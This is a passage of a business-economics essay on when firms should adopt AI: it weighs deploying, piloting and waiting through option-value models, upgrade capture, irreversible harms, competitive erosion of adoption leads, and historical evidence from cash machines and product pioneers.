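A firm that deploys now pays an unrecoverable cost, I, but earns a surplus at once and learns from running the system. Unless the firm rebuilds the system, it gets only a share of later improvements in models. This share is called upgrade capture, ρ. If models improve from 1 to 1.8 and ρ is 0.2, the firm operates as if they had reached only 1.16.

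A firm that waits pays nothing now. Later it sees how good the models have become and deploys only if that would be profitable. A firm that runs a pilot has the same choice later, but it has spent a small amount c to raise its capability in the meantime. In Tewari's model the pilot earns no surplus of its own. With M for the uncertain later quality of models and E for an average over the possibilities, the three choices are worth

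deploy: A k m − I + δ A (k + d) [m + ρ(E[M] − m)]

wait: δ E[max(A k M − I, 0)]

pilot: −c + δ E[max(A (k + ℓ) M − I, 0)]

Here d is what the firm learns by deploying, ℓ is what it learns from a pilot, and δ is a discount for money that arrives later.

In his main example, A and m are 1, k is 0.8, deploying costs 2, and δ is 0.95. Deploying adds 0.2 to capability, while a pilot adds 0.4 and costs 0.12. If the expected later quality is 1.8, the value of deploying depends heavily on upgrade capture:

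| | Upgrade capture 0.2 | Upgrade capture 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus now (0.8 × 1) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Cost of deploying | −2.000 | −2.000 |
| Quality the system gets later | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Later surplus (0.95 × 1.0 × that quality) | 1.102 | 1.558 |
| **Value of deploying** | **−0.098** | **0.358** |

The pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting is worth 0.014, regardless of how much later progress the firm's system would capture. Running a pilot is the best choice if the system would capture 20% of that progress, and deploying now is best if it would capture 80%. The pilot and immediate deployment are equally good at about 48%.

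Waiting is worth so little because the firm learns nothing while it waits. Its capability stays at 0.8, so it needs models of quality 2.5 for deployment to be worthwhile, and under Tewari's formulas the chance of that is only about 5%. After a pilot, it needs a quality of only 1.67, and the chance rises to about 57%. Uncertainty also makes the pilot more valuable, since the firm can decline to deploy if the models aren't good enough. If quality were certain to be 1.8, the pilot would be worth only 0.032.

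Faster progress can make immediate deployment less attractive relative to a pilot. People who urge firms to hurry because AI is improving so fast often overlook this. When Tewari raises the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 and keeps upgrade capture at 0.2, the value of deploying rises by 0.11 and that of the pilot by 0.61. Deploying then requires an upgrade capture of about 0.73 to match the pilot, up from 0.48.

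### What the example depends on

Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real firms. The pilot's advantage depends largely on the assumption that the firm learns twice as much from it as from full deployment. Yet he says that the firm may learn more from deployment, because it exposes the firm to real conditions. If the firm learned only as much from the pilot as from deployment, the pilot would be worth −0.045, and at an upgrade capture of 0.2 the firm would do best to wait. The pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more than about 0.29 to capability.

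The model hardly accounts for rivals. Tewari suggests subtracting a cost for business lost during a delay, but does not work out how competing firms would respond to one another. In the example, a pilot would have to cost the firm about 0.215 in lost business, roughly a quarter of the surplus from one period, before deploying at low upgrade capture became the better choice. Whether an early firm can take that much business depends on how quickly its rivals copy it.

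The model also assigns no cost to upgrade capture, although engineers spend time making a system easy to change, and the resulting system may run more slowly. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments affected by these questions. His calculations are easy to check, though, and his advice to commit late would not benefit every software company he might invest in.

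### How much firms gain from new models

Nobody seems to have measured upgrade capture directly, but a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat gives some idea of how hard upgrades are. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports answers given in October 2026 by people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the software around it.

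| Among respondents whose company had swapped a model | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost no extra engineering | 13% |
| A few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| More than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| New model did as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the software, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

The percentages are rough. VentureBeat's June survey on the same subject had 101 self-selected respondents (*Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*). If the October survey was about the same size, fewer than 50 people answered the questions about swaps, and chance alone could easily put the 70% off by 13 points in either direction.

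A few weeks of work can also cost little compared with what an upgrade saves. If two engineers on $200,000 a year each spend six weeks switching models, their time costs about $46,000. An insurer with $1 billion in office costs would recover that in less than three weeks if the switch raised its saving from 5% to 5.1% of those costs, a gain of $1 million a year. The same switch would rarely be worthwhile for a small tool that saves $50,000 a year. So the survey does not show that upgrade capture is low for large systems. The 45% figure is more worrying because those companies got worse results from the new model at first, although some may have switched to save money and expected a small drop.

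Marshall's interviews help explain the difficulty. Ren Zhang of the payments company PayPal said it now does less fine-tuning, partly because it has to repeat the work for each new model. Ben Kus of Box, which sells document storage and management software, blamed the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. Engineers tailor the harness to one model, and the next model may behave differently inside it. Box now tests models and harnesses together.

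Data from Vercel, a company that helps developers run websites and AI applications, suggest that switching is much easier. Its gateway passes requests from customers' software to many models. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on the gateway have a "half-life" of six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, an earlier report based on more than 200,000 teams, found that heavy users spread their work over more than 30 models on average.

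These figures probably overstate how easily an established firm can upgrade. Vercel sells the gateway, which is most useful to developers who want to switch models frequently. New applications also start on new models, so traffic can move quickly even if no existing application changes models. Marshall quotes Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, who would let a small model finish a larger one's work in an open coding challenge but would "probably stick to the existing model" in a working system.

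Before it spends the $20 million, a firm can take a week to test how much its system would gain from a better model. It can build a small version on last year's model, switch to a current one and measure how much of the improvement carries over. If very little does, the firm should change the design before going ahead.

### A clothing shop that tried three times

Joel Jensen's account of a family clothing shop shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether starting early helped. The shop tried to use AI twice in early 2025 and failed both times. It later succeeded within days using newer models.

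Supporters of early adoption could say that the failures prepared the shop for success, since by the third attempt its owners presumably knew what they wanted from the system and which mistakes to look for. But the shop may have succeeded mainly because the models had improved, in which case one that had ignored AI until then would have succeeded almost as quickly. The account includes no such shop, so we can't tell from it how much the earlier attempts helped.

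The third attempt went quickly, which limits how much the lessons from the first two could have been worth. Suppose the two failures took 100 hours of work and the success took 20 (both figures are invented). The failures saved the shop time only if a beginner would have needed more than 120 hours to get the same result with the newer models. That seems unlikely for a small shop, unless the early attempts also produced something lasting, such as a tidy list of its products.

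The shop would have lost little by waiting, since neither early attempt produced a working system or any savings. The greater risk was that it might conclude from two failures that AI did not work and not try again for years. The easiest useful thing to keep from a failed attempt is a written record of the task and the model's errors, so that someone can repeat the same test when a better model comes out.

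A large firm has more to learn than a shop, because more of its rules exist only in employees' heads. It also loses more if an attempt fails, though any rules it wrote down during it stay useful.

### Harm that is hard to undo

The only loss considered so far from adopting too early is wasted money. Adopting too early can also harm people outside the firm, and some of that harm remains after the firm switches the system off. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that may do such harm.

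In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or move to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples include mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster happens, some industries cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less. An industry should adopt the new technology when

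gain from using it now > chance that a disaster arrives now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

As time passes without a disaster, people have reason to think one is less likely, so it makes sense for more industries to adopt AI. The safest industries should go first, and most adoption should come late.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology are then stuck with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because they assume that a more capable technology also does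 more damage. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, gradual adoption is still best, but faster growth becomes a reason to speed it up.

The 40-year estimate results largely from the assumption that danger takes so long to appear. If it took two years on average and everything else stayed the same, their formula would give full adoption in under 12 years. They acknowledge that the right values are very uncertain.

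They also assume that people learn about the danger simply by letting time pass. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that this assumption matters. In his model, some harms come to light only when people use the technology, and wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 3 in each. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but shows whether it is harmful. If people can then stop using it, the second period is worth 0.57 (a 60% chance of gaining 1, discounted by 5%). They should therefore adopt it everywhere immediately, despite the expected loss in the first period.

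If they could never stop, it would be best not to adopt at all, given the same numbers. With a 30% chance of harm, it would be best to adopt in about three-fifths of cases, as a compromise between learning and the risk of being unable to stop. In this example, whether people can reverse a decision therefore matters more than how likely harm is.

An insurer faces the same question on a smaller scale. Suppose it handles 100,000 claims a year and a flaw in its AI system wrongly refuses 1% of them. If an audit finds the flaw three months after launch, the system will have refused 250 valid claims, or 25 if the insurer had used it for only a tenth of its claims. Starting small helps in that case. But if the insurer notices the flaw only after 25 customers have complained, 25 people suffer either way, and starting small just means that finding the flaw takes three months instead of nine days. The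 insurer should therefore have staff check a random sample of refusals rather than rely on complaints to reveal mistakes.

The organisation can correct most of these mistakes if it keeps records and reopens the claims, but it can't fully make up for a refusal that left a family without a roof all winter. Paying small claims is therefore a better first use of AI than refusing large ones, even if automating refusals would save more staff time.

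Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is mainly advice to governments. A firm looking only at its own profit will usually adopt faster than is good for society, because other people bear part of the harm. Governments could tax risky uses or keep AI out of the most dangerous industries for a time. The main lesson for a firm is to expect such rules where its mistakes would hurt other people, and to be able to switch the system off.

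### Choosing for one process

A firm can also use a pilot to find out whether current AI models are good enough, a benefit Tewari leaves out of his model. Suppose the insurer can find this out for certain with a pilot that costs $1 million and takes three months. If the AI models are good enough, it deploys them nine months earlier than if it had waited a year, which saves it an extra $37.5 million. If not, it waits and has lost only the $1 million.

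| Chance that current models are good enough | Deploy now, compared with waiting a year | Pilot first, compared with waiting a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$18.6 million | −$0.3 million | Wait |
| 20% | −$6 million | +$6.5 million | Pilot |
| 50% | +$15 million | +$17.8 million | Pilot |
| 80% | +$36 million | +$29 million | Deploy |

The pilot is best when the chance of success is between about 3% and 58%. That range is wide because the pilot is assumed to be cheap, quick and always accurate, and real pilots are seldom all three. If the pilot took nine months and the chance of success were 50%, the insurer would do better to deploy at once. Tewari warns that a firm with no rule for ending a pilot can keep paying for it indefinitely. The insurer should decide beforehand which results would make it deploy or stop.

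Deploying now makes sense when current models pass the firm's tests on real past cases, the yearly saving is large compared with the cost of the redesign, and engineers can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. Mistakes should also be easy to find and correct. Drafting routine letters often meets these conditions.

A pilot suits work where the models look promising but the firm doesn't know its own exceptions well enough, as with complicated claims. It should produce test cases, written rules and a decision about who is responsible, all of which remain useful with the next model. The firm learns much less from a polished demonstration that works with only one model.

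Waiting is best when models fail the tests by a wide margin, when a pilot would mostly teach staff the quirks of the current model, or when a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm. A firm that waits can still follow the technology cheaply. The insurer could build a reusable test from 1,000 past claims for about $8,300, assuming each claim costs as much to check as a fine-tuning example.

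## Whether rivals wipe out an adoption lead

An insurer that gets the timing right still has competitors who can rent the same model. A gain from using AI is any improvement on the firm's own past performance, such as the hypothetical insurer's saving of $50 million a year. The gain is a temporary advantage if rivals do not have it yet, and a lasting one if it remains after they adopt the same tools. The fifth premise requires only that a temporary advantage be worth more than it costs, but people who urge early adoption often promise a lasting one.

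### How competition passes savings to customers

Suppose the insurer has five million policies, so that its office work costs $200 per policy and AI saves $10 of that. While no rival has the saving, the insurer can keep its prices and earn $10 more on each policy. Once every insurer has it, one of them can cut its price by $2 to win customers and still earn $8 more per policy than before. The others have to match the cut, then another goes lower, and this continues until customers get most of the $10. An insurer that never adopted AI must now sell at the lower price with its old costs. AI can therefore become necessary for every insurer without making any of them more profitable.

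The economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, describes this process with a simple formula:

price = new cost + α × (old cost − new cost)

Producers keep only a share of the saving from a new technology as extra profit, and that share shrinks as competitors imitate them. Using American business data for 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that the share was about 7% in the first year. He assumed that it then faded by 20% a year, a rate consistent with how long firms keep renewing patents. On those figures, producers kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of new technology, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), NBER's summary of his paper. The share varies a lot by industry. Drug makers with strong patents can keep much more, while nobody can keep the benefit of better weather forecasts.

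At 7%, the insurer would keep 70 cents of its $10. But Nordhaus's estimate is an average for the whole economy, so it is a better guide to a saving that all insurers share than to one that a single insurer has for a few months.

Competition also makes the benefits of technology hard to see in company accounts. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* made this point about computers in 1996, and it applies equally to AI. In *AI Adoption in S&amp;P 500 Firms*, profit margins rose less with AI use in technology companies than elsewhere. Competition may help explain this, although the paper also mentions heavy spending on AI and selection.

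### What four months are worth

A saving of 5% on $1 billion a year is about $4.2 million a month, so a four-month lead brings the insurer about $17 million before its rivals catch up. The insurer also rents the model for four months longer than they do, which costs $3.3 million at $10 million a year. Redesigning its work costs another $20 million, and its rivals may pay less for theirs because they can use better tools and avoid its mistakes.

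| | Rivals redesign for 10% less | Rivals redesign for half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four months of savings | $16.7 million | $16.7 million |
| Four months of rent | −$3.3 million | −$3.3 million |
| Extra cost of the redesign | −$2 million | −$10 million |
| **Value of the lead** | **about $11 million** | **about $3 million** |

Even the better result is only about 1% of a year's office costs. The insurer would gain nothing from its lead if going first cost $17 million more than going second.

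The insurer has some influence over how long its lead lasts. *Competing in the Dark*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment with roughly 3,000 Italian firms that tested whether correcting their beliefs about competitors' technology changed their own plans. Factories that learned they were behind began installing or upgrading robots, according to a research brief in UCLA Anderson Review. A wider European study by some of the same researchers found that such information also encouraged investment in AI, though news from abroad had less effect. If the insurer announces its savings in a press release, it may therefore shorten its lead, and each month lost would cost it $4.2 million.

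A lead can be worth much more if the insurer learns something that speeds up its next adoption. Suppose three more generations of models follow, and each lets every insurer save another $50 million a year.

| Effect of the early start | Months ahead in each of the four rounds | Total value before extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer stays four months faster | 4, 4, 4, 4 | $67 million |
| Half the lead survives each time | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | $31 million |
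| Nothing carries over | 4, 0, 0, 0 | $17 million |
| The old system slows each later adoption | 4, −2, −2, −2 | −$8 million |

The last row is a real possibility if the early system has what Tewari calls low upgrade capture, because the insurer could then start each new round behind a rival with nothing to remove. (The table leaves out option value, which is a separate reason to wait.)

If going first cost the insurer $20 million extra, it would lose about $3 million on the first round alone. It would then profit from starting early only if some of its lead carried over into later rounds. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a lead carries over, although the case for adopting early depends on this more than on almost anything else.

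### The case against a lasting advantage

The business writer Nicholas Carr (2003) argued in *IT doesn't matter, part 1* that a resource gives a firm an edge only if it is scarce. He thought information technology no longer gave firms an edge, because every company could buy the same storage, processing and networks. Many managers believed it must be a source of advantage because it had become so important, growing from less than 5% of American companies' capital spending in 1965 to nearly half by the end of the 1990s. Carr compared it to railways and electric power, which became essential to business and stopped distinguishing one firm from another.

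As The Wilson Quarterly's *Is the Revolution Over?* notes, Carr accepted that companies such as American Airlines and Federal Express had got ahead of competitors through innovative use of computers. He thought such chances lasted only briefly, while a technology was still spreading. This is compatible with the fifth premise, since the insurer's four-month lead falls in such a period.

In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2025, the strategy scholar Jay Barney, the computer scientist David Wingate and their colleague Barclay Burns make a similar argument about AI. They say a lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to one company and impossible for others to imitate. They argue that AI is valuable but fails the other two tests. They expect each of the things that might keep it scarce, including computing power, algorithms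 and engineers, to become widely available.

They give the example of start-ups that offer cheap AI therapy, which all build on similar models and so will perform about equally well. One may lead at first with better instructions for the model or better transcripts to train on. In the long run, they expect the winner to be the company with the best relationships, such as one whose partners refer patients to it. They call the differences that remain after everyone has AI "residual heterogeneity", and think these will come from human creativity and drive.

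Their confidence in human creativity depends on the claim that AI recombines existing patterns and struggles to go beyond them. That claim is less convincing now than when they wrote, but their main argument doesn't need it. If models become as creative as people, every company will be able to rent that creativity, and companies will differ even less.

In a joint article, Barney and Martin Reeves, who chairs Boston Consulting Group's research institute, say they think generative AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to create one, but that it can increase the value of an advantage rivals cannot copy with AI. For example, an insurer with exclusive access to customers through a large bank would earn the saving from AI on more policies. Its advantage would still come from the bank contract, which it would have whether or not it adopted AI first.

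### What rivals cannot rent

The main reply to Carr and Barney is that firms can buy the same tool and use it very differently. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) divides the spread of generative AI into phases. Before 2022, access to a capable model was an advantage. ChatGPT ended that within months, and a firm's advantage now depends on how widely and how well its employees use AI. This account is plausible, but good use gives a lasting advantage only if competitors find it hard to copy.

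Some organisational practices are hard to copy because they depend on many others. A rival can learn that the insurer lets claims handlers approve small payments, but to do the same it may have to change its training, audits and managers' jobs. But the start-ups in the INSEAD experiment picked up valuable uses of AI in an hour a week, and employees take what they know with them when they change jobs.

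Evidence from an earlier change in management suggests that such advantages fade. In *Data in Action*, Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2016) used a sample of more than 18,000 American plants to study factories that began to base decisions on data. Later adopters produced about 3% more value than similar plants that had not adopted, after allowing for other inputs. The improvement came only after adoption, which makes it more likely that the practice caused it. But the performance differences shrank over time for both early and late adopters.

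Private records might also give the insurer a lasting advantage, since it collects corrections from its staff with every claim. Wingate, Burns and Barney reply that models are becoming more general and need less private data to learn a new task. Even if the records stay useful, a head start in collecting them soon matters little. At 100,000 claims a year, a four-month lead gives the insurer 33,000 records before an equally large rival has any. Two years after the rival starts, the insurer has 233,000 and the rival 200,000. Statistical error usually falls with the square root of the number of records, so the insurer's estimates would be only about 7% more precise. A rival twice the insurer's size would catch up within four months of starting.

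The insurer might also renew its lead with each new model, as in the first row of the table of four rounds. It would need test cases that still work, staff who have been through a redesign and a system that is easy to change. Speed alone may not be enough. A study in a Chinese management journal, *“First-mover” or “Fast-follower”?* (2026), finds that firms that adopt AI faster tend to have a stronger competitive position, but only up to a point, beyond which faster adopters tend to have a weaker one. The turning point comes sooner for firms that use AI more intensively, perhaps because they have more to change each time.

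### Cash machines and new products

Cash machines provide a good historical test, because all banks could buy them from the same kinds of supplier. Dos Santos and Peffers (1995), in *Rewards to Investors in Innovative Information Technology Applications*, followed 2,534 American banks from 1971 to 1983. Banks that installed the machines between 1971 and 1973 gained market share and kept it for a long time, while those that installed them between 1974 and 1979 gained none. Early adoption also led to a lasting increase in banks' income.

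The early American banks might have stayed ahead only because they went on to install more machines. *The Returns to Early Adoption of Information Technologies* separates the effect of adopting early from the effect of having more machines, using data on Spanish savings banks from 1988 to 2004. Of 76 banks, 11 already had a cash machine by 1981. The others had nearly caught up by 2000–04, with 1.26 machines per branch compared with the early adopters' 1.33. Yet the early adopters' estimated extra return on assets doubled, from 0.16 percentage points in 1988–91 to 0.33 in 2000–04, which is large relative to the average return of 1.09%.

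The best evidence against Carr's view comes from only 11 early adopters. When the researchers allowed a machine's value to vary with a bank's size, rural branches and technical staff, the early adopters' extra return per machine fell by about a quarter and was only marginally significant.

The study also casts doubt on learning, the usual reason for expecting a lasting lead from AI. The researchers do not think learning explains a difference that persisted for so long, because the later banks had plenty of time to learn as well. They suggest instead that early banks could take the best sites, hire scarce staff and win customers who then found it a nuisance to leave. If they are right, a firm should use its lead to secure something rivals cannot get later.

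The insurer could try this with faster claims. If this attracted 50,000 customers during the four months, and each brought in $60 of profit a year for five years, they would be worth $15 million, nearly as much as the saving itself. But most policyholders seldom make a claim, unlike bank customers, who used cash machines every week, so they may not notice that the service has improved. AI that only reduces the accounts department's costs will not attract customers.

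Research on new products also gives reason to doubt that going first secures a market. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced the history of product categories through books and articles, many written as the markets developed. This let them include failed companies, which earlier studies mostly missed. In the 36 categories they analysed fully, 47% of the first sellers had failed. First sellers had an average market share of 10%, counting failures as zero, and only 11% still led their market.

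Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at around 30%. Part of the difference arose because companies classified themselves, and 52% of the firms in one widely used database claimed to be pioneers. Trommer's Red Letter, for example, went on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which many people would name as the first light beer.

Golder and Tellis found that the companies leading each market when it first grew quickly did much better than the pioneers. Only 8% of these early leaders failed, their average market share was 28%, and 53% were still in the lead. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources to the market.

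That comparison makes following look safer than it is. The pioneers include every first seller, good or bad, but the early leaders include only firms that had already succeeded, so followers that failed before leading a market are missing. Golder and Tellis also measured market share and not profit, so a pioneer that later disappeared may have made good money first. And they studied firms that had to persuade people to want a new product, while the insurer is only using a new tool to sell the insurance it already sells. Their results are a good reason not to count on a permanent lead, but they don't show whether four months of savings are worth having.

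### Where a lead matters more or less

A short lead is worth most where one company is likely to take most of the market. In an online marketplace, buyers attract sellers and sellers attract buyers, so a small early difference can grow. If the winner's position is worth $1 billion and four months raise a start-up's chance of winning from 30% to 35%, the lead is worth $50 million, three times what it is worth to the insurer. Even so, a lead doesn't guarantee success. In Golder and Tellis's data, Magnavox sold the first video game console in 1973, but Nintendo, which entered in 1985, led the market by the time of their study.

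In regulated industries, the gain from adopting AI early can depend more on the timing of price reviews than on rivals. Regulators often fix the prices of water and electricity networks for several years at a time. Suppose a network company can save $50 million a year with AI, and the regulator resets its prices every five years to match its costs. If the company starts saving one year after a review, it keeps $200 million before the next one. If it starts four years after the review, it keeps only $50 million, even if it is the first in its industry to adopt AI.

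In some regulated markets, a firm needs approval before it can use a new system. If approval takes every insurer six months, a rival that applies four months late cannot make up the delay by spending more. But the first applicant may have to work out with the regulator what evidence is acceptable, and later applicants can then follow what they agreed.

A tax office has no competitors that could force it to pass on its savings or take its customers if it adopts AI late. Adopting AI four months sooner would save an agency with the insurer's costs about $17 million, which it could spend on better service. It would also keep benefiting after other agencies caught up.

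Organisations without rivals also have good reason to share what they learn. Suppose the first of ten similar agencies publishes its test cases and written rules, and this saves each of the other nine $3 million. The public gains $27 million, more than the first agency's four months were worth. A private insurer that did the same would cut its competitors' costs. Many charities have the same reason to share as public agencies, although some compete for donations and contracts.

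### The costs of hurry

A firm that mainly wants to be early may measure how much AI it uses instead of what it gets for the money. In a July opinion article, *The AI adoption race is over. The AI cost war has begun*, Joshi (2026) says that many companies treated higher token use as a sign of higher productivity and were worse off for it. If the insurer set its 5,000 employees a usage target, and each ran up $20 a day in model charges without saving any time, it would spend $25 million over 250 working days, half of what it hoped to save in a year. Four months of this spending would use up half the value of its lead.

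Firms can also pay too much for tools that are not ready. *The Second Mover Advantage*, a 2026 report from Boston Consulting Group, says that executives who invested early "paid a steep premium" for immature technology. It adds that those who invest last will get the same capabilities as everyone else and no advantage, and concludes that the time to invest is now. A consultancy stands to gain from that conclusion, but the point about early buyers is more credible because it does not flatter the clients who moved first.

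Security failures can do more damage than wasted spending. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat tool, to copy customer data from hundreds of companies that had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases. Those companies may not have rushed to adopt it, but every AI tool that can read customer records gives attackers another way in, and a firm in a rush is less likely to limit what the tool can access.

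If the insurer delays its launch by a month for a security review, it gives up about $4.2 million in savings. Suppose a serious breach would cost it $50 million. The review then pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than about eight percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one review. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers whose records are stolen. The insurer can avoid most of the conflict between speed and security by involving its security staff in the redesign from the start, so that their checks add little or no delay.
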